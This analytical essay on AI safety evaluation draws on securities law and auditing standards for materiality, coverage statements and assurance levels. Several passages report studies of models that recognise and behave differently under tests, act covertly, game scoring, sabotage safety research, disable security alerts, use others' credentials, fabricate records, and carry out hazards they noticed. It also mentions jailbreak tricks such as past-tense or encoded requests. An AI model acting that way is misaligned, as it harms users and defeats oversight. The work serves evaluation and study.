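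Bowen and colleagues' *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) illustrates this with models that have since been replaced. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about as often as o1 but scored only 55% on the chemistry test. Testing only knowledge would have missed the difference between GPT-4o and o1, and testing only refusals would have missed the difference between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

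This was a demonstration, not a full safety evaluation. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the models to answer. They also set their thresholds for danger arbitrarily.

Turning safeguards off can be difficult. If a developer trains a model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, there is no earlier version without refusals, and the developer has to make one specially. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models in its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although they still refused some tasks. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version without reporting how often it refused. If markers count refusals as failed tasks, a model that refuses a task it could do will appear unable to do it. Developers who report a capability test with safeguards off should therefore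 report how often the model refused.

### Other conditions, and the effort behind a test

Evaluators also choose which tools the model has, which languages they use, how long each task lasts and how hard they try to bring out the model's abilities. A determined attacker would try harder to bring out those abilities than evaluators did in the first test of GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws. Length matters because a user can change the subject gradually during a long conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

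*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured how much the setting can matter, using six models that can control robots. Each of the eleven tasks combined an innocent instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, a person asks the robot to move a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt ran the tasks in six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Every setting gave the model the information that revealed the danger.

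The models took the dangerous action in 14% of the chat runs and 47% of the runs with the simulated arm. They put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 runs when they gave a single answer, and in 69 of 120 when they acted step by step. In 73% of all unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead, so failure to recognize the danger does not explain most of them.

The three models with published weights accounted for the increase, and the three closed models showed no measurable increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are published, went from 2% in chat to 80% with the arm. In chat it had looked as safe as OpenAI's models, so a buyer could not have told from the chat results which model would be dangerous in a robot. Eleven tasks in a simulator cannot show how often real robots would cause harm, but they do show that a chat test can miss a large difference between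 models.

### Evaluation awareness as a limit on coverage

A model's belief that it is being tested is also a test condition, and evaluators have little control over it. If that belief changes the model's behaviour, the evaluation shows only how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Running more trials of the same kind makes that result more precise but doesn't show how the model behaves under other conditions.

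Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of both and asked which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. The models were asked to make this distinction, so the results do not show that they make it unprompted during ordinary tests.

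Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search it for remarks about being tested. Evaluators cannot rely on these remarks alone, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore treat them as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests.

Evaluators also can't apply a standard correction, because awareness of being tested can push results in either direction. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, so those models looked safer when they knew. By contrast, OpenAI found that models respected warnings less often in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied this gap in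 six models, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that it ranged from about 10 to 37 percentage points.

Hsu and Arnesen argue that a model responds to what it thinks the test is for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions and that they should therefore ignore the warning. Some other difference between the runs could have caused this gap, so the researchers also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

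The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Even so, its method suggests that evaluators can compare test behaviour with records of real use, where those exist, and report the gap. Before release there are no such records, but evaluators can still check how easily the model distinguishes the test from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK's AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and whether the models could tell such simulations from real use. Evaluators need to repeat the check for each new model, because it may detect a simulation that earlier models did not.

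### The inputs

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that real people had typed to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, whether Kaur measured similarity by the words in each prompt (0.18 against 0.057) or by a neural network's representation of its meaning (0.19 against 0.055).

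The comparison matters when a developer cites a clean result on AdvBench to claim that its chatbot is safe for the public, even though requests for bombs predictably differ from requests for help with homework. Passing HarmBench as well is not enough to support that claim. On other measures of distance, Kaur found the two benchmarks about as far from each other as from the real queries.

A clean test result places no limit on failures in real use unless there is some link between the test inputs and the real ones. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers only to teenagers in distress, and gives them every time. If one test prompt in 100,000 represents such a user, the chatbot has a 97% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without a failure. It would still fail in 20% of real conversations if one in five were with such a user. That share could just as well be 2% or 90%, because the test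 result contains no information about who will use the product.

Testers can bound the failure rate in real use if they state and defend an assumption about how test inputs relate to real ones. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in real use as in the test, the real failure rate is at most k times the test failure rate. With k = 10, a bound of 0.1% on the test failure rate gives a bound of 1% in real use. Testers have to justify k, which requires some knowledge of what users ask.

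Kaur's comparison does not cover attackers, because the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble real attacks, as its designers want. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Such a collection would help, but attackers would remain unpredictable because they see which requests fail and try something else, such as putting the request in the past tense or encoding it. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to hold back whole families of attack and report how the system performs on them. A chatbot that blocks familiar attacks but fails against the held-back ones has probably learned to recognize particular wordings rather than the harm behind them.

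### A required list or a threat model

There are two ways to decide which harms, objects, conditions and inputs a safety evaluation must include. One is to require the same tests for every system. The other is to derive the tests from a threat model, which is an account of how the particular system could lead to harm and through whom.

A required list of tests makes results comparable. The security company Gray Swan runs one called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. On its measure of how often models game their scoring instead of doing the task, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*. A buyer can compare these figures because both models were tested on the same criterion. But the list had to grow, and Gray Swan and Nvidia recently added 12 tests to bring it to 17 criteria. A model tested on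 the whole earlier list had therefore been tested on less than a third of the current one.

Some failures are too unusual for anyone to list in advance. At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched off the alerts. To find such failures, OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for them. Infobae reports that these audits caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Open searches like this are harder to compare between companies because each one proceeds differently.

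A threat model suits the system better than a general list does. A company that sells laboratory robots would have good reason to ask what happens when a beaker of bleach stands next to one of acid, but a general list for chatbots is unlikely to include that question. However, whoever writes the threat model can make it too narrow. If the company considers only malicious instructions, it excludes every task in SayDo, because none of the instructions there are malicious. If it also assumes that a trained technician always watches the robot, it can exclude most of the remaining hazards.

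The better arrangement is to require a short list as a minimum, add a threat model for the specific system, and have evaluators give a written reason for every listed item they skip. Readers can then notice a suspiciously narrow threat model by comparing it with the list, and a new harm from one company's threat model can be added to the list for everyone. Some work will be wasted, because a few required tests will be pointless for any given system.

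### Writing a coverage statement

A coverage statement sets out what the evaluators tested, what they did not test, and what they assumed when applying their results to the untested cases. It builds on Barnett and Thiergart's proposal that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations.

Take the invented chatbot for over-the-counter medicines again. Pharmacists put 3,000 questions to it, checked the dose in every answer and found none that was dangerous. The company claims, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot gives a dangerous dose in at most 0.1% of replies to questions like these. Its coverage statement might look like this:

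| | Tested | Not tested | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Dangerous doses for adults | Doses for children; dangerous combinations of medicines; requests from people who want to overdose | Customers ask only about adults taking one medicine as intended |
| Object | Version 4.2 on the pharmacy's website | The phone app, which uses a smaller model | The company changes neither the model nor its filter |
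| Conditions | Filter on; single questions; English | Filter off; follow-up questions; Spanish | Answers do not get worse later in a conversation |
| Inputs | Questions written by pharmacists | Customers' own questions; attempts to trick the chatbot | Customers ask about the same medicines, in similar words |

Writing the assumptions down shows that some are weaker than others. The one about harms is false, because parents will ask about their children. The company has to test the system on those questions, block them or tell customers not to rely on the answers. It can check the assumption about inputs after a limited trial by having pharmacists mark a random sample of customers' real questions. The assumption about the object holds only until the next update. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state such conditions and to lapse automatically when the conditions no longer hold.

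An assumption should be specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong. "Customers ask about the same medicines" is better than "the test questions were representative" because someone can check it against the logs. The "not tested" column can't list everything the evaluators left out, so it should list the things a reader might otherwise think they had tested. Here that includes the phone app, because a customer would expect it to give the same answers as the website.

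Some gaps in testing are dangerous to publish. If a company announces that it has never tested its filter against requests in a particular code, attackers learn where to start. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception to disclosure for details that would alert attackers to new methods. The company can tell the public that it left one kind of attack out of its tests and give the specifics to the outside experts who review its assumptions.

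## Which gaps and findings are material

The "not tested" column of a coverage statement could run to thousands of lines. The company behind the medicine chatbot has probably never tested it in Welsh or with customers who type only in capitals. A pharmacy chain in Ohio is unlikely to care about those gaps, but it would care if the chatbot had not been tested on doses for children. Accountants have a similar problem, because no large company's accounts are free of errors. They call an error or omission material if it matters to the people who rely on the accounts.

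Materiality determines what a developer must tell readers, not whether a system is safe enough to release. A developer can disclose a material fault and still sell the product, and informed customers may reasonably buy it.

### The legal test

American courts take their test of materiality from the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of the voting shares in TSC Industries and placed five people on its ten-member board. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a document recommending the deal.

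Northway, a shareholder, sued over what the document left out. The document did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. It reported that an investment bank had found the terms fair, but omitted the bank's valuation of the warrants to buy National shares that were part of the payment. The bank valued them at about $3.50 each when they were trading at $5.25. At the lower value, and at that week's share prices, the premium for TSC's common stock fell from 22% to 2%.

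Under the Supreme Court's test, a missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would think it important when choosing how to vote. The Court rejected as too loose a lower court's test, which asked only whether a reasonable shareholder "might" consider the fact important. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, but nobody has to prove that it would have changed the vote.

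The Court's test for a material omission requires more than a remote possibility that the omitted fact would matter to a shareholder. It doesn't require that the fact would change the shareholder's vote, because a shareholder may take a fact seriously and still vote the same way. Both points differ from the common description of a material omission as one that could change a decision.

The Court worried that if the threshold were too low, managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. But managers also control what goes into the document, so the Court wanted doubts resolved in the shareholders' favour. Both points apply to model reports. A developer can hide an untested harm deep in a long report almost as well as by leaving it out. The developer also knows better than its readers which tests it skipped, so when it is unsure whether a gap matters, it should disclose the gap.

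The Court sent the case back because reasonable people could disagree about whether the omissions were material. Shareholders already knew about National's stake and its five directors, so they had less to learn from being told who chaired the board. Similarly, a developer that prominently states it tested only single questions hardly needs to add that it never tested a twenty-minute conversation. But the same omission matters a great deal if the developer claims that the chatbot is safe for "everyday use".

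### Uncertain events

A gap in testing may hide a serious fault or nothing at all. The Supreme Court dealt with similar uncertainty in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, though its representatives were meeting a potential buyer over those two years. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued. Basic argued that merger talks were not material until the two sides had agreed on the deal's price and structure.

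The Court rejected that rule. It weighed an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude, so an unlikely event can be material if it would be serious enough.

Defenders of the company's rule also argued that early disclosure could wreck negotiations. The Court replied that the need for secrecy may bear on whether a company has a duty to disclose information, but not on whether the information matters to investors. Safety evaluators need to separate these questions too. A company may have good reason to keep the details of a gap from attackers, but the gap isn't immaterial just because disclosing it would be dangerous or embarrassing.

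Evidence of a risk can also be material before anyone has proved the risk. The law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* describes a case about Zicam, a product that some users linked to losing their sense of smell. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a ruling that information about the possible link was material even without a statistically significant correlation. By the same reasoning, a school choosing a chatbot would want to know if three testers had each gotten it to encourage self-harm, even though three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

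### Why a percentage does not settle the matter

Many accountants used to treat an error of less than 5% as immaterial. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, accused some companies of exploiting such limits by deliberately recording errors small enough to stay below them, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

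The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) gives the example of a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor call the errors immaterial because they are below 5%. The SEC's staff accepted a percentage as only the first step of the analysis. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, affects compliance with a loan agreement or increases managers' pay. The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a rule of the Commission, but its definition of materiality follows the Supreme Court's.

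Small errors can matter in the same way in a safety evaluation. Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot gives a dangerous dose in at most 0.1% of replies, and a grading mistake makes a rate of 0.102% look like 0.098%. The difference is only four replies in 100,000, but it turns a failure into a pass. An equally small mistake could hide that a new version is worse than the old one.

The SEC's staff were especially suspicious of deliberate errors. Intent does not make an error material, but managers who distort a figure on purpose presumably expect readers to care about it. Evaluators can draw the same inference about a developer that drops eleven awkward prompts from a test without disclosing it.

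### Planning for small errors

Auditors still need a number to plan their work. *International Standard on Auditing 320 Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), explains how they choose one. They often start with a percentage of a base, such as 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer or 1% of total revenue or expenses for a non-profit organisation, but they may choose higher or lower percentages.

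For a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $10 million, 5% gives an overall threshold of $500,000. If the auditors looked only for errors larger than that, they could miss four errors of $150,000, which add up to $600,000. They therefore plan their tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality, so that the errors they miss and those the company leaves uncorrected are unlikely to add up to more than the overall threshold. The IAASB gives no formula for the lower figure, which depends partly on what the auditors know about the company and the errors they found in earlier years.

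Auditors also keep a running list of the errors they find. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 450* (2016) allows them to leave out only errors that are "clearly trivial". An older edition, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 450*, explains that "clearly trivial" does not mean "not material", because clearly trivial errors are of a wholly different and smaller order of magnitude. The manufacturer's auditors might leave out a $500 error, but they would list a $40,000 error even though it is far below $500,000.

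The SEC's staff want auditors to consider each error on the list separately and then all of them together. Errors in opposite directions do not necessarily cancel out. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and reports the correct profit.

### From accounts to AI systems

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) applies some of these ideas to AI. It proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks a system against published criteria drawn from a law or standard, and applies it to a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In the version it develops most fully, the company tests its own tool and submits the evidence. The auditor judges whether the evidence is appropriate and sufficient, and whether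 it contains a material misstatement.

Lam and colleagues set no numerical threshold for materiality. To judge it, an auditor may run statistical tests, review the company's reasons for an important choice, or check for attempts to deceive the auditor. They leave the decision to auditors trained in both the subject and auditing procedures, so two competent auditors following the framework could still disagree about which errors matter. All of them list an affiliation with BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, so they write from experience but also have a commercial interest in them.

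The main parts of the accounting method have rough equivalents in a safety evaluation:

| | Audit of accounts | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Investors and lenders | Customers, regulators and the public |
| Decision | Whether to invest, lend or vote for a deal | Whether to buy, use, permit or restrict a system |
| Base | Profit, revenue or assets | Number of uses, and total harm over a period |
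| Overall threshold | Error large enough to influence readers | Amount of a stated harm large enough to influence readers |
| Performance materiality | Lower figure for planning tests | Lower limit for each test or gap |

Auditors judge what is material by the common needs of their readers as a group. The IAASB also lets them assume that these readers know something about business and will study the accounts with reasonable care. The readers of a safety evaluation have less in common. A lack of tests in Spanish may be material to a clinic in Miami but not to a law firm in Leeds, so an evaluator has to state who the report is for.

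The IAASB's guidance on public bodies is a closer model for safety evaluations than its guidance on companies. Legislators and regulators are often the main readers of a public body's accounts, and their decisions need not be economic. Auditors of any organisation can also set a lower threshold for items where readers care about smaller amounts, such as managers' pay. Safety evaluators could do the same for gaps and findings that concern children or people in distress.

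Profit is a sensible base for investors because they care about an error in proportion to the company's size. But if the threshold for injuries were a percentage of all uses, a company with ten times as many customers could injure ten times as many people before the injuries counted as material. A customer deciding whether to use a product cares mainly about the chance of harm per use, while a regulator also cares about the total. An evaluator who writes for both should report the rate and the total.

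### When small gaps add up

Suppose the medicine chatbot gives 100,000 replies a month, and the pharmacy would want to know if more than 100 of them contained a dangerous dose. The company has not tested questions about children (5,000 replies a month), questions in Spanish (4,000) or follow-up questions (3,000). Its pharmacists think the failure rate for any of these groups could plausibly be as high as 1%.

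The three gaps could then hide 50, 40 and 30 dangerous doses a month. Each number is below 100, so a company that considered the gaps one at a time could call them all immaterial. Together they could hide 120, not counting dangerous replies to the questions the company did test. If the company had set a working limit of 25 for each gap, it would have had to test all three groups or disclose that it hadn't.

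The total is approximate. It counts a Spanish follow-up question about a child three times, which makes it too high. But it could be too low if the chatbot is worse at such questions than at any of the three kinds separately. The 1% is also a judgement, and the pharmacists should explain how they reached it. Better answers about adult doses would not make up for worse ones about children.

### An agent that does ten million tasks

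Suppose an AI agent does ten million office tasks a month for 500,000 customers and fails on one task in 10,000. It would fail 1,000 times a month.

If each failure is a date in the wrong format, which takes a minute to fix, customers spend a total of about 17 hours a month on fixes. Few buyers would care, so the finding is not material. The evaluator should still check for exceptions, because a wrong date on a court document could make someone lose a case. It would also matter if most of the failures affected a single customer.

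If each failure permanently deletes a customer's records, almost any buyer would want to know, even though the failure rate is still 0.01%. The average customer gives the agent 20 tasks a month, or 240 a year. If every task carries the same independent risk, that customer's chance of losing records within a year is 1 − 0.9999^240, or about 2.4%. A developer that advertised the agent as "99.99% reliable" would be accurate but would omit the most important fact, which is that failures delete records. If the developer can restore deleted records within an hour, it should report that too, so that buyers can decide how much the backup reassures them.

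Suppose a power company gives the agent access to its control systems, and one task in a billion would black out a whole region. This failure is 100,000 times rarer than the deletions. But over a year of 120 million such tasks, the chance of at least one blackout is about 11%. This risk is material when its probability is weighed against its magnitude, as the Court did in *Basic v. Levinson*.

Evaluators would almost certainly not see the blackout in a test. Even 30,000 test tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in 10,000. The evaluators would have a material gap even though they had no finding to report. Accounting offers little help, because the IAASB accepts that auditors cannot practicably design tests to detect errors that are material solely because of their nature. AI evaluators cannot set catastrophic failures aside in the same way. They need other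 evidence, such as proof that the agent has no permission to send commands to the grid. Otherwise they have to state that the tests do not support the claim that the agent cannot cause a blackout.

Weighing probability against magnitude can also make far-fetched risks seem material, because someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to offset a tiny probability. If the agent caused a blackout in one task in a trillion, the chance of a blackout within a year would be about 0.012%, and reasonable readers could disagree about whether that matters. Evaluators can keep far-fetched cases out of the report by asking for a credible account of how this agent, with these permissions, could cause the disaster.

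### Findings, gaps and changes

If the office agent deletes records in three of 30,000 test tasks, the evaluators have a material finding. They observed the fault and can estimate how often it happens, though they may still argue about its importance.

It is harder to judge whether a gap is material, because nobody knows what the missing test would have found. An evaluator has to ask how likely a bad result is, how much it would matter, and whether readers would assume, unless told otherwise, that someone had done the test. In a hiring example from Lam and colleagues, a tool displays candidates on several pages, and employers are far more likely to contact those on the first. A bias test that ignores which page candidates appear on could miss this source of unfairness. Lam and colleagues want the auditor who notices the problem in the company's risk assessment to alert the auditor reviewing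 the bias test.

A change is material if it makes an earlier result a poor guide to the current risk, even if the model stays the same. If customers begin giving the office agent a billion tasks a month, the same failure rate produces 100,000 deletions instead of 1,000. If the agent could previously only read records and can now edit them, buyers can learn little about deletion from the old tests. Auditors must similarly revise their threshold when they learn something that would have led them to choose a different one, such as a company's decision to sell a major part of its business.

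Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to lose their value quickly, because jailbreaks, prompting methods and model designs keep changing. They expect conclusions about logging and access controls to last longer, and those about a company's governance to last longest. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but evaluators can reasonably use them to decide where to look first for material changes.

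### Harms without a common unit

Evaluators cannot add a leaked medical file to a dangerous dose the way an accountant can add a $40,000 error in wages to a $90,000 error in stock. They can reduce the problem by setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm and adding up gaps only within that kind.

But separate thresholds can hide the overall risk. A product might fall just under the limit for each of ten harms and still be too risky overall for a hospital to buy, so someone has to judge the product as a whole and write down the reasons. Auditors also make judgements that they can't express in dollars, but they can start from a dollar total. Safety evaluators often have no such total, so they are likely to disagree more often than auditors do, and materiality will be a less exact tool for them.

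### Who sets the threshold, and for whom

A developer that chooses its own threshold can choose one that its product will pass. Accounting gives reason to worry about this, even apart from Levitt's complaint, because managers have often called errors above 5% of earnings immaterial, arguing that earnings were unusually low that year.

Developers should therefore fix the threshold before testing, when nobody knows which figure would produce a pass. They should also publish it with their reasons. This would go further than the IAASB's rule for auditors, who must record their thresholds, the factors behind them and any revisions, but only in the audit documentation. A developer could still choose a lenient threshold, but outsiders could object to it before the release.

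A fixed threshold is still open to the Court's criticism in *Basic v. Levinson* that a bright-line rule, though easy to follow, covers too much or too little. Developers can answer this criticism by treating the threshold as the SEC's staff treat 5%. They would report anything above it and still consider whether anything below it matters for another reason. They could lower the threshold at any time, but would have to publish and explain any increase made after seeing the results.

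Another objection is that the American cases and the SEC's bulletin protect investors, whose interests differ from the public's. The SEC's staff expressly did not address whether investors might care about something for non-financial reasons. A chatbot could worsen the eating disorders of a few hundred teenagers without ever noticeably affecting its developer's profits.

The European Union's sustainability reporting rules address this difference through "double materiality", under which a matter is material if it significantly affects the company's finances or if the company significantly affects people or the environment through it. The second test is usually the important one for a safety evaluation. It also covers people who never chose the product, such as a patient whose records a clinic's agent deletes. A regulator may be the only reader able to act on that patient's behalf. Applying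 both tests makes reports longer, so evaluators should still treat information as material only if there is a substantial likelihood that it would matter to one of these readers.

Regulators could list a few severe harms for which the developer has no discretion over what is material, such as deaths, permanent loss of customers' data, and usable help with a weapon that could kill thousands. Any confirmed case of a listed harm in testing would then be material, however rare, and so would a failure to test for a listed harm that the system could plausibly cause.

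American securities law already has a rule of this kind. An auditor who discovers an illegal act must tell the company's managers and make sure its audit committee knows, even if the act has no material effect on the accounts. The only exception is for acts that are clearly inconsequential.

Any such list will be incomplete, so developers would still have to apply the ordinary test to harms not on it. Unless regulators word it carefully, the list will also catch some harmless cases, such as a chatbot naming a poison found in every school chemistry book, which is not usable help with a weapon. Some unnecessary disclosures will remain, but for harms this severe they are a smaller problem than letting a developer decide that a death was too rare to mention.

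## How confident the evaluator must be

Suppose the pharmacy and the chatbot company agree that more than one dangerous dose in 1,000 replies would be material. The evaluators still have to decide how sure they must be that the true rate is no higher than that, which affects how long they need to test. Accountants call two levels of confidence "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance", and people who write AI laws and audit proposals have borrowed both terms.

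### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors of a company's accounts must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants, defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Auditors reach it when they have enough good evidence to make the risk of approving misstated accounts acceptably low.

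IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) extends the idea to other subjects, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law, so it is the closer model for a safety evaluation. It allows either reasonable or limited assurance. With limited assurance, the evaluator does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong, but the work must still raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount.

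Evaluators word their conclusions differently at the two levels. Suppose the company states that version 4.2 of its medicine chatbot gives a dangerous dose in at most 0.1% of replies. With reasonable assurance, the evaluators would write that in their opinion the statement is correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, they would write that "nothing has come to our attention" to make them believe it is materially wrong. This second conclusion describes what the evaluators noticed rather than the chatbot itself, and what they notice depends on how much they examine.

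The IAASB requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done, usually in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does. The report must also warn readers that its level of assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. This warning is hard to reconcile with the IAASB's guidance, which allows limited assurance to range from barely useful to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and readers can tell them apart only by the summary.

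For limited assurance, the evaluators might interview the company's pharmacists, read its test results and check 200 replies themselves. For reasonable assurance, they would also have to find out how the company controls the quality of its figures, and asking the staff would not be enough. They might open the production system to see whether the filter was on, then check several thousand replies. Even in limited assurance work, evaluators who find a sign of a material problem have to keep investigating until they can decide whether the problem is real.

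Neither level corresponds to a percentage. The IAASB says that practitioners ordinarily cannot quantify the level of assurance, so reasonable assurance does not mean 95% statistical confidence. Evaluators who report 95% confidence from 2,995 clean trials have quantified only the uncertainty due to chance. Their figure does not account for the possibility that they tested the wrong version or used a bad marking rule.

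The right level of assurance depends on the consequences of a wrong conclusion. The IAASB accepts that these can be so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to readers. Most people would probably consider an AI system giving usable help with a mass-casualty weapon to be that serious.

Evaluators can also use both levels in one report. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a model report that does this for a listed company. An evaluator could likewise give reasonable assurance about doses, which pharmacists can check against a reference book, and limited assurance about whether customers become too dependent on the chatbot.

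### Why auditors do not promise certainty

Auditors check samples instead of every transaction, and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Some figures in the accounts, such as the value of an unfinished building, are estimates that no extra checking can make exact. Managers may withhold information or collude to forge documents, and auditors have no legal power to search the premises. They also have to finish while the accounts are still useful. IFAC accepts that even a properly planned and performed audit may therefore miss a material misstatement.

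Even with these limits, IFAC says that difficulty, time and cost are not valid reasons for omitting a procedure that has no alternative or for accepting unpersuasive evidence. A safety evaluator could apply the same rule to a launch date. If the company wants to release its chatbot on Friday but the dosing tests will take until the following Wednesday, the evaluators should either give a narrower conclusion on Friday or wait until Wednesday to give the full one.

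### When the evidence is missing

A scope limitation exists when evaluators cannot get the evidence they need. Someone may have deleted the logs by accident, the event they needed to observe may already have happened, or the company may refuse access. If the evaluators can get good enough evidence another way, there is no scope limitation. For example, they may be able to run the tests themselves if they cannot see the company's test records.

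What they write next depends on whether the possible effect is confined to one part of the subject or is pervasive, meaning that it affects much of the subject or something fundamental to understanding it. The IAASB provides for these conclusions when the problem could be material:

| | Confined | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators lack evidence they need | Qualified conclusion ("except for ...") | Disclaimer: they give no conclusion |
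| Evaluators find that the claim is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |

Suppose the chatbot company won't let the evaluators test its phone app. The evaluators could conclude that the company's statement is correct except for possible errors in the app, which they could not examine. If the company also refuses to say which version of the model its website uses, they cannot tell whether any of their results apply to the product. They would then have to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw. Evaluators who know about such a restriction in advance and expect it to lead to a disclaimer should normally turn the work down.

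An AI system's own behavior can limit what an evaluator can conclude. Apollo Research in effect disclaimed a conclusion about a Claude 4.6 model because the model so often expressed awareness of being tested. Anthropic could not have removed that limitation by handing over more documents.

A disclaimer leaves the reader with no conclusion, which may suit a company that has something to hide. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AI auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason (an "adverse inference"). The IAASB also allows an evaluator to treat a refusal to give information as evidence. But a company may have an innocent reason for refusing, such as protecting a customer's privacy, so Brundage and colleagues want a fair process for settling these disputes.

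### The audit risk model

IFAC uses the term audit risk for the risk that auditors approve accounts that are materially wrong, and divides it into parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises before anyone checks for it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditors then miss it. Some auditors relate them with a formula, usually this one:

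audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose auditors will accept an audit risk of 5%. They cautiously set inherent risk at 100%, as if a material error were certain to arise, and estimate that the company's checks would miss half of such errors. Detection risk can then be at most

0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 0.10, or 10%

The auditors therefore have to plan procedures that would catch at least 90% of the material errors that reach them. If the company had no working checks, control risk would be 100% and they would have to catch 95%.

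The 5% is the share of all audits in which the auditors approve accounts that are wrong. The share of approved accounts that are wrong is higher, about 9%. In 100 audits like this one, 50 sets of accounts would still be wrong after the company's checks, and the auditors would miss five of them. They would approve those five together with the 50 sound sets, so five of the 55 approved sets would be wrong. This assumes that the auditors never reject sound accounts. IFAC leaves that risk out of the definition because it is ordinarily insignificant.

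The terms translate to the medicine chatbot as follows:

| Term | Meaning for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Inherent risk | The chance that the model, before any filter or correction, gives dangerous doses too often |
| Control risk | The chance that the company's filter, tests and release review fail to stop this |
| Detection risk | The chance that the outside evaluators miss what remains |

Under this formula, trusting the company's checks too much can leave audit risk far above the target. Suppose the company persuades the evaluators that its checks catch 90% of such faults. Control risk is then 10%, and the evaluators can meet the 5% target with a test that misses half of the remaining faults. If the checks actually catch only 20%, the audit risk is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

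### Why the factors are hard to estimate

IFAC calls the assessment of these risks a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement, and lets auditors express it in words instead of percentages. AI evaluators have less experience to base that judgement on. Accountants have seen the same kinds of payroll and stock errors in thousands of companies, but nobody has long experience with a model released last month. Evaluators can avoid guessing the inherent risk by setting it at 100%, but they then need to do more testing.

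Control risk is hard to estimate because a filter may work well until attackers find a way around it. A rule that two managers must sign every large payment can also fail if the managers collude, but people don't regularly publish new ways to defeat that rule, as they do for AI filters. Detection risk depends partly on elicitation, and evaluators may not know how much of a model's ability they have failed to bring out. They can test their procedures on systems with known faults to learn how often they catch faults of that kind.

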